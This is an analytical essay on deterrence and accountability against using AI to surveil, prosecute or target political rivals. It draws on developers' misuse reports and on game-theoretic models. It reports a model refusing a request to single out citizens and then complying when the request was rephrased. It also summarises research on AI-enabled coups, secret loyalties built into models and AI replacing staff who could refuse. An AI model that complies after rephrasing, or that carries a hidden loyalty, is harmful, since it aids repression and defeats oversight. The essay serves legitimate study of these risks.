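# What restrains governments and AI developers from using AI against political rivals

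## The abuses in question and the ways of holding someone to account

Governments watched, prosecuted and harassed their opponents long before computers existed. AI makes this easier, because software can read, sort and compare more records in an afternoon than an office of clerks could in a year. The concern is that people who control AI systems will use them against political rivals. A political rival here is anyone whose lawful activity threatens a power-holder's position, such as an opposition politician, critic, journalist or organiser. The power-holder is usually a government, but it can also be a company that develops AI, whose rivals are its critics and the officials who might regulate it. Courts, voters, journalists and a power-holder's own employees can all impose consequences for such conduct.

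### What accountability means

Accountability is an arrangement in which a power-holder must explain its conduct to someone who can penalize it for that conduct. Goetz and Jenkins (2004), in *Accountability*, take the two parts of this definition from the political scientist Andreas Schedler (1999). "Answerability" means making power-holders explain their actions, and "enforceability" means punishing them for bad ones.

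In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars have disputed whether consequences belong in the definition. Bovens includes them because an actor who faces no possible sanction is only providing information, but he does not require that the sanction be imposed. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined public image, and they can come from somewhere other than the forum, as when an ombudsman exposes waste and parliament punishes the minister.

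Transparency alone falls short of this standard, since a government can publish its conduct without anyone having the job of scrutinising it. Technical prevention also differs from accountability, as a case from Mali shows. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the AI developer's report on customers it has banned, describes a consultant who used the company's model Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards, and one component writes a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain records, and a check in this component at first stopped officers without a warrant from getting a dossier, but the operator had that check removed. A technical barrier that the power-holder controls lasts only as long as the power-holder wants it or fears the consequences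 of removing it. Accountability would have required a judge or legislator who could ask why the check was removed and punish someone for it.

Deterrence is restraint that comes from fear of a penalty. Bovens notes that officials anticipate bad verdicts and adjust their policies in advance. Judging conduct after the fact can therefore still deter abuse, provided the expected penalty outweighs what the abuse would gain.

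### Three uses of AI against a rival

The first use is surveillance, the gathering and analysis of information about a rival's movements, contacts or opinions. In its report, Anthropic describes two linked units that it ties, with high confidence, to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies. One unit ran a network analysis of 155,216 tweets that identified 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The AI read and sorted the tweets, while people chose the material and the question and had to decide what to do about the 39 accounts. The units' shared case-management system gave each subject a file with a national ID number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, plus a tab marked "action". Anthropic does not report what action, if any, followed. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling but carried out many requests to build the surveillance software.

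Legal manoeuvring means going through a rival's records in search of something to charge. For example, Bill Pulte, whom President Donald Trump put in charge of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, the regulator of the mortgage financiers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, referred four people to the Justice Department for mortgage fraud. The Office of Senator Cortez Masto's *Letter to GAO re FHFA Mortgage Fraud Investigations* (2025) identifies them as New York Attorney General Letitia James, Senator Adam Schiff, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook and Congressman Eric Swalwell. According to the property trade publication The Real Deal (2025), employees complained internally that senior officials had improperly asked them to open the mortgage files, so people appear to have done the searching. An AI system with access to loan applications, tax filings and insurance forms could do this work by comparing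 every statement a person had ever signed and listing the contradictions. A prosecutor would still have to bring the charge, and a grand jury and a judge would have to let it proceed.

Targeting means singling out a rival for harassment, exclusion or force. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked the chatbot to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents. One target was Hui Bo, who posts on X. The user said that operators provoked Hui into arguments, filed thousands of complaints about Hui's replies and set up dozens of lookalike accounts. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but found that Hui's account was restricted and that several impostors appeared above it in search results. The status reports describe using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and drafting,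 but people still did much of the work. One province alone claimed 300 operators, and plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives.

AI can also help pick the victims. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user linked to a Chinese police academy had Claude name ten private citizens for "control", which covered intercepting petitioners, issuing coercive summonses and monitoring people closely. Claude refused at first but complied when the user rephrased the request. Officers would still have had to carry out any of those measures.

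Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether AI played any part in an abuse. *Automating Repression Beyond Borders* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026), a study of how states pursue critics abroad, gives the example of the Israeli company NSO Group's phone spyware, Pegasus, which does not fundamentally depend on AI. AI's role can also be unclear in domestic cases. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) reports that a Russian pensioner named Yuri received three years of restricted freedom for writing "No to War" on buildings. The authorities identified him from surveillance footage, but the article does not say whether software or an officer recognised him. The distinction makes some difference to accountability, because each task that passes to software removes a person who might have refused to do it or talked about it.

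### When an investigation is legitimate

Some politicians commit fraud, and exempting them from investigation would destroy accountability. The fact that a rival is under investigation therefore proves little. Three signs help to distinguish abuse from ordinary law enforcement, though they are a working test and not a legal standard.

- **Prior suspicion.** Evidence of an offence should lead investigators to a person. In an abuse, they start with the person and look for an offence.
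- **Equal treatment.** Someone with the same facts and different politics should face the same inquiry.
- **Independent authorisation.** Somebody who does not answer to the rival's opponent should have to approve the intrusive steps.

On the first sign, Pulte said a "tip" had prompted the search and did not elaborate. In March 2026 he sent prosecutors two more referrals against James, this time alleging insurance fraud, and both cited social media posts by a longtime legal adviser to Trump (Collins, 2026, *Top Trump housing official issues new criminal referral for New York AG*, CNN).

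On equal treatment, the Democratic senators' letter, quoted by RISMedia (2025), said that Pulte's public accusations appeared to fall only on prominent Democrats and public officials. Goddard (2026), in *Bill Pulte Scrutinized Mortgages of Todd Blanche*, quotes a later Wall Street Journal report that Pulte had also examined the mortgages of Blanche, then the second-ranking official at the Justice Department. Some officials believed that Pulte wanted leverage to speed up the other investigations. His lawyer denied that he had examined or reviewed those files, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Busted Building Dirt File on MAGA Rival*. If those officials were right, the inclusion of Blanche did not make Pulte's search more even-handed.

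The evidence in the James case is most mixed on authorisation. A grand jury indicted her in October 2025 for bank fraud and making false statements to a lender, and she pleaded not guilty. A judge then dismissed the case because the appointment of the interim US attorney, Lindsey Halligan, was invalid. The ruling did not decide whether James broke the law or whether politics drove the charges. All three signs are grounds for suspicion, but none is proof. They apply equally to Trump's complaint that James's civil fraud suit against him was political.

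AI can also work against abuse. A program that checked every mortgage in the country against one fixed rule, and passed on the worst discrepancies with the names removed, would treat people more equally than most human investigators do. If someone typed a single name into the same program, that use would fail the first two signs.

### Who can impose a cost

| Channel | Who acts | What the power-holder may lose | What the channel needs |
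|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Prosecutors, juries, judges | Liberty, money, office | A prosecutor free to charge the people in power |
| Civil suits | The injured person, through a court | Damages, or the right to continue | A victim who knows, and who can show a concrete injury |
| Legislatures | Members, committees, audit offices | Budget, powers, office | Access to records and the votes to act on them |
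| Elections | Voters | Office | A fair contest, and voters who know and care |
| Press exposure | Journalists, researchers and whoever reacts to them | Allies, staff, customers, standing | A leak, a document or a mistake |
| Refusal by staff | Employees, officials, soldiers | The ability to carry out the abuse, or its secrecy | People still in the chain who can afford to say no |
| Refusal by suppliers | Companies that sell the system | The tool | A supplier who can see the use, and no ready substitute |

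Elections are the most familiar way to hold a government to account, but they are seldom enough by themselves. *The Self-Restraining State*, which includes Schedler's chapter on accountability, argues that democracies also need public agencies able to restrain the government between votes. These agencies depend on information, which often comes from staff or the press.

Fannie Mae's ethics and investigations units looked into whether Pulte had obtained the records improperly. The matter went up to the housing agency's inspector general, whose office gave a report to federal prosecutors. The ethics staff lost their jobs over the inquiry, as The Real Deal's *Fired Fannie Mae investigators probed Bill Pulte's mortgage fraud hunt* (2025) recounts. The senators' letter led the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, to open an investigation, which it confirmed in CBS News'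 *Congressional watchdog opens probe into Trump housing finance head Bill Pulte*. The court threw out the James indictment. These setbacks may have hurt Pulte, but they did not stop him from making the new referrals afterward.

It also matters who is punished. Bovens distinguishes four ways a forum can respond when an organisation has done wrong: punish the organisation as a body, punish the person at the top, hold every member responsible, or judge each individual by what they contributed. He considers the individual approach the fairest. It is also the hardest, since outsiders struggle to work out who did what inside a large agency. The choice affects deterrence, because a fine that the treasury pays may mean very little to the official who gave the order.

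### Three kinds of power-holder

The available channels of accountability depend on who runs the AI system. No supplier can cut off a government that runs its own. The Chinese teams in OpenAI's report claimed to use open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines. In October 2025 the same ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Secrecy weakens the other channels too. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* finds that intelligence services do their AI-assisted analysis almost entirely in secret, and that Britain exempts its own services from many of the rules it makes.

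When a government buys AI from a company, the company can also refuse to help. It can set a usage policy, the contractual terms on what its system may not be used for, and close the account of a customer who breaks them. However, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out that government contracts often forbid the supplier to retain any data, so the supplier may never learn of a breach. A ban can also come too late. Anthropic stopped the Malian consultant's design work, but the finished platform runs on local models, and the company acknowledges that closing the account did not affect it.

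A company acting for itself has no police or prisons. It also has no voters, so it answers only to courts, regulators, the press, customers and its own staff. But it does have information about its users. Anthropic and OpenAI could describe these operations because they could examine what customers typed, in enough detail to reconstruct a police unit's working methods. A company could examine a journalist's or legislator's conversations in the same way, though nothing in either report suggests that either company has done so. Forethought adds that companies, like governments, have needed large numbers of people to get anything done, and that AI could weaken this check on whoever is in charge. It still considers government a special case because of its size and its monopoly on legitimate violence.

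The two developers' reports are valuable evidence of what people have attempted, but they cover only abuses that the companies detected and chose to publish, and Anthropic says its cases are not typical. They do not establish how common such abuse is, or how many officials considered it and held back.

The question is which of these ways of holding power-holders to account have changed what they do, and under what conditions. A law or a punishment does not show restraint if the conduct continues. Nor does a refusal that only moves the abuse elsewhere, as when the Takaichi campaign lost one tool and continued. Successful deterrence is harder to identify, because an official who considers spying on an opponent and decides against it leaves nothing for a journalist to find. Case histories will therefore tend to record the times when deterrence failed. Comparisons between countries and controlled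 experiments can catch some of what those histories miss.

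## When the prospect of punishment restrains a ruler

Since Gary Becker's 1968 essay, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (1974), economists have analysed ordinary crime by comparing the expected penalty with the expected gain. The same comparison applies to a minister considering using an AI system to search a rival's records. Unlike a burglar, however, the minister may have some control over the people who would impose the penalty.

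### The expected penalty

Let B be the benefit of an abuse to the person who orders it. Let p be the chance that the abuse comes to light, q the chance that punishment follows once it has, and L the loss that the punishment inflicts. The threat deters the abuse when

p × q × L > B

Suppose an official would gain 10 from an abuse (B), would have a 0.5 chance of being punished if it were exposed (q), and would lose 40 if punished (L). The expected loss from exposure is then 20, so the chance of exposure (p) has to be above 0.5 to deter the official. An official who believes that only one such abuse in three is exposed will go ahead. The decision depends on the official's own estimate, which may be badly wrong.

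If a friendly prosecutor cuts q to 0.2, the average loss from exposure is only 8, and even certain exposure no longer deters. The law can also lower q. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the US Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their core constitutional powers, and presumptive immunity for their other official acts. At the hearing, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked whether a president who ordered the military to assassinate a corrupt rival would be immune, and Trump's lawyer replied that this "could well be an official act" (López and Dancy, *The Paradox of Punishing for a Democratic Future*, 2026). A president could much more easily describe an order to watch a rival as official.

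Nagin concludes in *Deterrence*, from recent reviews of research on crime, that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Becker's theory seems to favour punishments that are rare but severe, because catching people is expensive and, in the formula, doubling the loss from punishment (L) raises the expected penalty as much as doubling its probability (p).

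One explanation, from Becker's own theory, is that the certainty of punishment deters people who like taking risks more than its severity does. A gambler would rather face a 5 per cent chance of losing 400 than an even chance of losing 40, though the average loss is 20 in both cases. Punishment also tends to arrive late. If an official discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, a loss of 40 that is ten years away feels like a loss of about 15 today, and with q at 0.5 no value of p would deter the abuse. L also has a ceiling, because nobody can lose more than their office, wealth, liberty and life.

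Nagin's evidence concerns ordinary offenders, whom the police can arrest once caught, but a ruler who gets caught may still control the police. Raising p therefore helps most where q is not already close to zero. AI may raise p because software keeps records, or lower it because software replaces people who might have talked.

### Who punishes the ruler

If a ruler appoints the prosecutors and commands the police, q depends on whether enough other people will act together. The political scientist Barry Weingast models this as a coordination problem among citizens in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). In the model, a ruler faces two groups and can violate the rights of one, both or neither. Each group then decides whether to resist. Each group that resists bears a loss, and resistance succeeds only if both take part.

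Suppose the government builds files on the organisers of one party. That party cannot stop it alone, and the other party's supporters may benefit. They will still help if they expect that otherwise they will have no allies when the ruler later targets them. If both groups reason this way, a self-interested ruler leaves both alone. But if each group expects the other to stay at home, the ruler can target one of them and remain just as safe. The model does not guarantee that the groups will cooperate.

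The two groups also need to agree on what counts as a violation. If one group would resist wiretaps and the other would resist only arrests, the ruler can wiretap safely. A written constitution helps because it sets limits in advance, and each group knows that the other has read it.

*Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) extends the game to a large population. In each period the ruler divides a sum of money among the citizens and keeps the rest. Citizens can protest at some personal cost, and the ruler falls if enough of them do. The ruler could always take the whole sum once and then lose office, so behaving well has to be worth at least as much as that single theft. If the sum is 100 and the ruler values each period at 90 per cent of the one before it, the ruler must keep at least 10 per period, because a stream of 10s discounted at that rate adds up to 100. If the ruler values each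 period at only 50 per cent of the one before it, the ruler must keep at least 50. Fearon notes that this discount can stand for the chance of surviving in power. A ruler who expects a coup next year has little to lose from being removed, so L in the inequality is small and the threat of removal has less force.

These results assume that everyone can see what the ruler did to everyone else, which is seldom true of surveillance or selective prosecution. A victim may know about only their own case, or not even that. Fearon shows that if citizens see only how the ruler treats them personally, and small protests go unnoticed, there is no peaceful and stable outcome in which the citizens get anything. The ruler can cheat them one at a time, because no victim's protest is large enough to alert the rest.

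Fearon's solution is regular elections. Everyone can see whether a vote took place on the due date, so a ruler who cancels one sends every citizen the same signal at the same time. The election result also combines what millions of people separately know about how the government has treated them. If a ruler loses and refuses to leave, everyone can see that violation too.

Elections also help when citizens cannot tell misconduct from bad luck. In another version of the model, a single citizen represents the public, and honest government produces visibly good results only 80 per cent of the time. Without elections, the citizen can keep the ruler honest only by rebelling whenever results are bad, and so throwing out an honest ruler one period in five. If the sum is 100, the discount is as before and a rebellion costs 20, the citizen gets at best 53.6 per period on average. An election that lets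 the ruler leave peacefully raises this to 57.6. Voters face similar uncertainty when the government indicts an opposition leader, because they may be unable to tell an honest case from a fabricated one.

On Fearon's theory, the threat of revolt protects the holding of elections much better than it protects the candidates. Elected rulers often undermine democracy gradually, by charging one opposition figure with a crime, buying one newspaper or packing one electoral commission, and no single step is a clear signal to rebel. Using AI to read one candidate's messages would be another such step, and it would also be secret.

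Independent monitors can make small violations easier to see. Fearon cites Susan Hyde's study of Armenia's 2003 presidential election, where observers were assigned to polling stations almost at random. In the first round, the incumbent's vote was on average almost 6 per cent lower at the stations with observers. This suggests that people who rig votes respond to the risk of discovery, although a polling station is far easier to observe than an intelligence agency's servers. Monitors can also disagree with one another, which again leaves citizens with conflicting signals.

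### Limits as insurance

Courts could raise q without a revolt, but rulers have reason not to want courts that can punish them. Mark Ramseyer proposed in 1994 that a party accepts an independent judiciary if it expects to lose office at some point, because it will then need the courts' protection. Tom Ginsburg developed this account in 2003.

Suppose two parties compete for power, and whichever one governs persecutes the other. Each year of persecution benefits the governing party by 10 units and harms the opposition by 15. A party that expects to govern half the time loses an average of 2.5 units a year, so it would do better if courts restrained both parties. A party that expects to govern 90 per cent of the time gains an average of 7.5 units a year and would do better without such courts. The break-even point is 60 per cent.

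Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, models this argument formally and finds that support for independent courts lasts only under certain conditions. Political competition has to be strong enough that each side expects to need protection. The judges have to be fairly moderate, since a government that sees too much of its agenda blocked loses more than it gains from the protection. The parties must also dislike risk and care about the future, because a leader who thinks only about the next election will not accept limits now in return for safety in ten years.

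How much a party would suffer from losing power matters as well as how likely it is to lose. In the example, raising the harm of being in opposition from 15 to 40 moves the break-even point from 60 to 80 per cent, so even a fairly dominant party would accept the courts. *The Demand for Insurance* (Epperly and Zeng, 2025) estimates this harm from the share of a country's earlier postwar leaders who were punished with prison, exile or death after leaving office. In 1970 the share was over 60 per cent in Venezuela, 12.5 per cent in Costa Rica and zero in India. Across 85 democracies between 1960 and 2006, courts were more independent where the combination of electoral competition and the danger of punishment was greater.

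That pattern does not prove that politicians made courts independent as insurance. Boston and colleagues argue in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence* that independent courts can be a by-product of ineffective legislatures, which leave judges to settle policy and are too weak to rein them in. Independent courts may also protect guilty leaders. Epperly (2022) finds in *The Provision of Insurance?* that former leaders were significantly more likely to go unpunished where courts were independent. Some of those leaders were presumably innocent people whom a dependent court would have convicted, but others may have been guilty, and for them judicial independence lowered q.

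A party that dreads being out of power has another option, which is to make sure that it never loses.

### Leaders who cannot afford to leave

The main objection to relying on punishment is that it may push a leader who has already committed serious abuses to commit more. The threat of prison comes too late to prevent the earlier abuses, but it makes leaving office dangerous. The leader may respond by rigging the next election, jailing the challenger or spying on the opposition. Staying in power also keeps q low, because the leader still controls the people who would bring the charges.

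Suppose the earlier abuses are public knowledge, so that a leader who leaves office has a 0.5 chance of losing 40, an expected loss of 20. If spying on the opposition raises the chance of staying in power by 30 percentage points, it reduces that expected loss by 6. Adding this to the ordinary benefit of 10 raises B in the inequality to 16, so p has to exceed 0.8 instead of 0.5.

Harsher penalties are less effective here than against a leader with a clean record. Doubling L to 80 lowers the required p to 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the clean leader. If p is below 0.3, no penalty will work, because every increase in L also raises the value of staying in office. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that a new abuse adds a full new penalty, whereas someone who already faces life in prison has little more to lose.

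There is evidence that leaders do think this way. In *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, Krcmaric (2018) found that before 1998, leaders who had presided over mass atrocities went into exile at virtually the same rate as other leaders. Since then, they have been about six times less likely to go than other leaders. In 1998, governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court, and British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines had been able to retire to Hawaii in 1986, but Muammar Gaddafi of Libya fought on in 2011 until rebels killed him. Exile is still possible for some leaders. Bashar al-Assad of Syria, one of Krcmaric's examples of leaders who clung to power, escaped to Moscow in December 2024.

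Krcmaric concludes that the threat of punishment discourages leaders from committing atrocities, because they know they would lose the chance to retire safely, but encourages those who commit them anyway to keep fighting. Most abuses against political rivals are much less grave. A president who had a rival's tax file searched would usually face a far smaller penalty than a war criminal, so the threat would do less to deter the search and would give the president less reason to cling to office afterward.

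One reply to the objection is to offer an amnesty so that a leader can resign safely, but this works only if the leader believes the promise. Chicago Policy Review's *Intermestic Dynamics of Power Transitions in Dictatorships* (2017) describes a formal model in which this depends on the opposition's own record. If the opposition is innocent and the international court is strong, the dictator expects the opposition to break its promise and stays in power. If the court is weak and both sides have committed crimes, both fear a trial and may reach a deal. Such promises can be fragile. Uruguay's amnesty law had survived a popular referendum, but the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in 2011 that it had no legal effect.

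Amnesties also weaken deterrence for the next leader. If officials come to expect an amnesty more often than not, q might fall from 0.5 to 0.2. A leader would then expect to gain from the original abuse even if discovery were certain. Comfortable exile has the same drawback, and it requires a host country that will not hand the leader over.

The need for such bargains varies by regime. Escriba-Folch and Wright (2011) expected prosecutions in neighbouring countries to keep dictators in power only where the rulers had few domestic guarantees of safety after leaving office. Their later article, *Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival*, uses personalist dictatorship, in which power rests with one individual, as a sign that such guarantees are weak. A ruling party that can survive a change of regime and win seats again can better protect its members. Courts that would give a former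 leader a fair trial should also make resignation less frightening, which is a further argument for insurance.

Another approach is to prosecute subordinates and leave the leader alone. The Conversation's *Prosecuting ex-presidents for corruption is trending worldwide* describes how prosecutors in Mexico pursued minor figures and spared top party officials under the Institutional Revolutionary Party, which governed for most of the 20th century. This calmed the party's fears when the country became democratic in the 1990s, but corruption flourished.

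Despite the Mexican result, the threat of punishment could still prevent abuses that need many helpers. An analyst who expects to go to prison for searching a rival's records may refuse to do it, even if the minister who gave the order is safe from punishment. But the analyst has to believe the threat, and a leader who can pardon subordinates can remove it.

The fear that rulers will cling to power to avoid prosecution also has limits as a general argument against trials. In countries that had moved towards democracy, López and Dancy found that prosecuting officials for human rights violations did not make losing parties less willing to accept election results, although political polarisation was higher. Their data mostly concern officials of a former regime, so they are weaker evidence about a sitting president who has committed crimes.

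### The cost of a damaged reputation

Exposure can hurt even if no court ever acts. A politician may lose votes or allies, and a company may lose staff or customers. This reputational cost needs its own term in the inequality, because it does not depend on q:

p × (q × L + R) > B

With the original numbers and an R of 15, the p required for deterrence falls from 0.5 to about 0.29. If the government controls the courts and q is zero, exposure can still deter if p is above about 0.67. Reputation therefore matters most where legal punishment is least likely, but only if exposure still damages a ruler's reputation there.

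R can fall to zero when a leader's partisan supporters believe that the target deserved it or that the accusation is a smear, because the leader then loses no votes from exposure. R can even become negative. López and Dancy cite reports that donations to Donald Trump's campaign soared after his first indictment in 2023, and that the campaign announced nearly $53 million in new donations after his conviction in 2024. However, polling also found a small shift towards Joe Biden after the verdict.

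Controlled media have a similar effect. A leak can expose an abuse to foreign newspapers and a few lawyers without reaching the people whose support the ruler needs. The ruler may also need the support of only a few people. Fearon's model allows for rulers who reward only a handful of organised groups, such as the army and large landowners, and give everyone else nothing. Outrage among everyone else then does the ruler little harm unless they can organise.

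R also depends on whether disappointed supporters have an acceptable alternative. Voters who dislike what their party did may dislike the other party more. An AI developer has similar protection if customers cannot easily replace its product. A hospital or ministry that has built its work around one company's model may disapprove of how the company treated a critic and still renew the contract.

### Conditions that evidence can test

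If this reasoning is right, evidence from real governments and companies should show the following.

1. Abuse becomes rarer when the chance of discovery rises, even if the penalties stay the same.
2. Harsher penalties change little where discovery is unlikely or where the power-holder controls the courts.
3. Rulers respect limits that everyone can see, such as election dates, more than they respect the privacy or legal rights of individual opponents.
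4. Governments that expect to lose office accept stronger courts than governments that expect to stay, provided they can also expect fair treatment afterwards.
5. The threat of prosecution works best on people who have not yet committed a serious abuse. Among those who have, it leads to more attempts to hold on to power, especially where there is no safe way to leave.
6. Prosecuting subordinates reduces abuse where the leader needs their help and cannot protect them.
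7. Exposure without legal punishment restrains a power-holder only if the supporters, staff or customers it depends on learn of the abuse, object to it and have an alternative.

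## How AI changes the chance of being caught or refused

A minister who wants a rival's records searched has usually needed several people to fetch them, read them and write up the results. Any of these people can refuse, stall or call a journalist. According to the many-hands argument, this need for helpers restrains people in power, and AI weakens the restraint by doing the helpers' work.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a varied and imperfectly loyal workforce as a significant safeguard against tyranny. Forethought gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something worse. Human helpers also limit what a leader can ask for, because they expect reasons that obedient software would not need. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled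 Coups*, the Forethought researcher points out that a leader who wants to dismantle democratic checks has to give supporters a plausible reason for each step.

A refusal stops an abuse only if the leader cannot find someone else to do the job, but finding someone else does not help the leader once the abuse has leaked.

### The arithmetic of leaks

Suppose that each person who takes part in an operation has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, and that one person's decision has no bearing on another's. The chance that all n participants keep quiet is 0.98 multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of exposure is

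p = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

With 50 participants, p is about 64 per cent. If AI does most of the work and only five people remain, p falls to about 10 per cent.

In the earlier example, the official would gain 10 from the abuse and lose 20 on average if it came to light. With fifty participants, the expected loss is 12.7, which is enough to deter the official, but with five it falls to 1.9. The risk of exposure deters the official only if the operation needs at least 35 people, or 17 if the official would also lose 15 in reputation when exposed. Harsher punishment could hardly make up for having so few participants, because the loss from punishment would have to rise from 40 to more than 200 to deter the official from a five-person operation.

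In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) built a model of this kind to test popular conspiracy theories and estimated its leak rates from known scandals. Those rates may be too high, because the estimate leaves out secrets that were never uncovered. Even so, in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes calls each person's chance of leaking in any given period "minuscule". The 2 per cent used here is only an illustration, and the chance of exposure depends heavily on it. If each person's chance were 0.1 per cent, an operation of 50 people would have a 5 per cent chance of exposure, so needing that many people would not have deterred the official even before AI.

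The risk also builds over time. If the 2 per cent is an annual figure, five people who run a surveillance programme for ten years face the same 64 per cent risk as fifty people who run one for a year. Cutting staff therefore protects a quick search of a rival's file better than it protects a permanent programme.

### When people do not decide independently

Colleagues seldom decide independently whether to comply with an order, because they share a boss, a political outlook and a fear of the same punishment. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, explains in the AXRP interview that soldiers in a coup try to join whichever side they expect to win. A unit will therefore tend to comply or refuse as a group.

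Suppose the group is equally likely to be loyal, in which case nobody would leak, or disaffected, in which case each member would have a 4 per cent chance of leaking. The average chance per person is still 2 per cent, but the chance of exposure for a group of 50 drops to 44 per cent, and the official goes ahead. Counting the people involved can also mislead, because a clerk who fetches one record may not know what it is for.

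| Assumption | Chance of exposure, 50 people | Chance of exposure, 5 people |
|---|---|---|
| Each leaks independently, at 2 per cent | 64% | 10% |
| Even odds that nobody would leak or that each leaks at 4 per cent | 44% | 9% |
| Only one in five knows enough to leak, at 2 per cent | 18% | 2% |
| Each leaks independently, at 0.1 per cent | 5% | 0.5% |

The official in the example holds back only if the chance of being caught or refused is above 50 per cent. Shared loyalties and ignorance both weaken this restraint in large groups, so AI may remove less of it than the simple calculation suggests. But a leader who cuts a staff of 50 to five also chooses which five to keep, and will presumably keep the most loyal. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, notes that the original results assume a constant number of participants, so they do not directly apply to an agency that is replacing its staff.

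An AI system might refuse an order, and experiments can test how often models do. But fifty copies of one model will tend to make the same decision, so the chance that at least one refuses is roughly the same as for a single copy. Davidson suggests using systems from two separate developers, with one able to shut the other down.

### Three routes to doing without helpers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could let a small group seize control of a state. Each would also make it easier to act against a political rival without a coup.

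Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them alone. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, because there will be pressure to build systems that obey the law. But a president can argue that government software should follow presidential directives, and it is hard to specify what a system should do when laws, orders and norms conflict. A war or other emergency also leaves less time for scrutiny. Governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use these powers only against opponents, and no employee could leak the list of targets.

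A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. The head of an AI company could order the company's AI systems to build one into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors. A government might then buy systems that secretly served the company's head, and perhaps no other human would know. In April 2025 Forethought judged that slipping such a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult because it took so much technical work. If AI did that work, fewer people would be in a position to notice. Detection methods may also improve, but outside auditors could lack the access or computing tools to use them.

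Exclusive access gives a few officials or executives far more capable AI than their opponents and overseers have. They could use it to plan political strategy, find gaps in the law or break into computer systems. An auditor with weaker tools might fail to recognise what the group was doing, even if a full human staff witnessed it.

These scenarios assume AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, but called the number "very made up". Searching one opponent's records requires much less capable AI. The surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service already writes dossiers on demand.

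In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar extends the argument to people outside the chain of command, since AI could also take over the work of the journalists, judges and civil servants who check power. She grants that almost everyone, including some of today's elites, would lose if a tiny group took control, and so would have reason to resist. But she says they may not notice in time, may be distracted by war or unemployment, or may accept a share of the wealth. In Weingast's model, too, groups with a common interest in resisting can fail to act together. When the victim is a single rival, most people don't even lose anything they can see.

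### The errors of mass prediction

AI also makes mistakes, some of which hurt the government that relies on it. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes the "autocrat's calibration dilemma". A system that scores citizens by the threat they pose needs a threshold above which the police act. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also flags harmless people, who may turn against the regime. Raising it spares harmless people but misses more opponents.

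In one example, a system is 99 per cent accurate and one person in 10,000 is a real threat. In a population of one million, 100 people are threats, and the system flags 99 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900, or 9,999 people. Only about 1 per cent of those flagged are real threats.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI cannot remove the dilemma. The arithmetic alone does not prove this. If a system wrongly flagged only one harmless person in 10,000, about half of its flags would be correct. A 99 per cent accurate system could achieve the same result with a second check on everyone it flagged, if that check were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first. Human analysts are too slow to check every alert, but cheap AI labour might do it. Their argument depends more on their other two observations, that people change their behaviour to avoid detection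 and that local officials distort the data to please their superiors.

An inaccurate surveillance system can still silence people, because citizens who believe the state sees everything may censor themselves even if it doesn't. This is a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or association because they fear being watched or punished.

The dilemma restrains a government looking for unknown opponents. A government that wants to act against an opposition leader or a newspaper editor already has the name, and Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works much better once the state has a suspect. Officials in China's Henan province needed a list of bank depositors but no prediction when they reportedly turned the depositors' Covid health codes red in 2022 to keep them from travelling to a protest.

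When the target is already known, errors can even help the abuser by supplying a pretext for an official inquiry. Suppose a program compares 300 of a rival's past statements with other records, and wrongly reports a contradiction in 1 per cent of cases. Even if the rival has been honest every time, the program has a 95 per cent chance of reporting at least one contradiction.

### Logs that outsiders can read

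Replacing people with software removes witnesses but can also create records. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and leave records that other AI systems can search. In the five-person operation, leaks alone gave a 10 per cent chance of exposure. If an outside inspector also reads the logs and has a 60 per cent chance of recognising the abuse, the chance of exposure rises to 64 per cent, the same as for a 50-person operation without logs.

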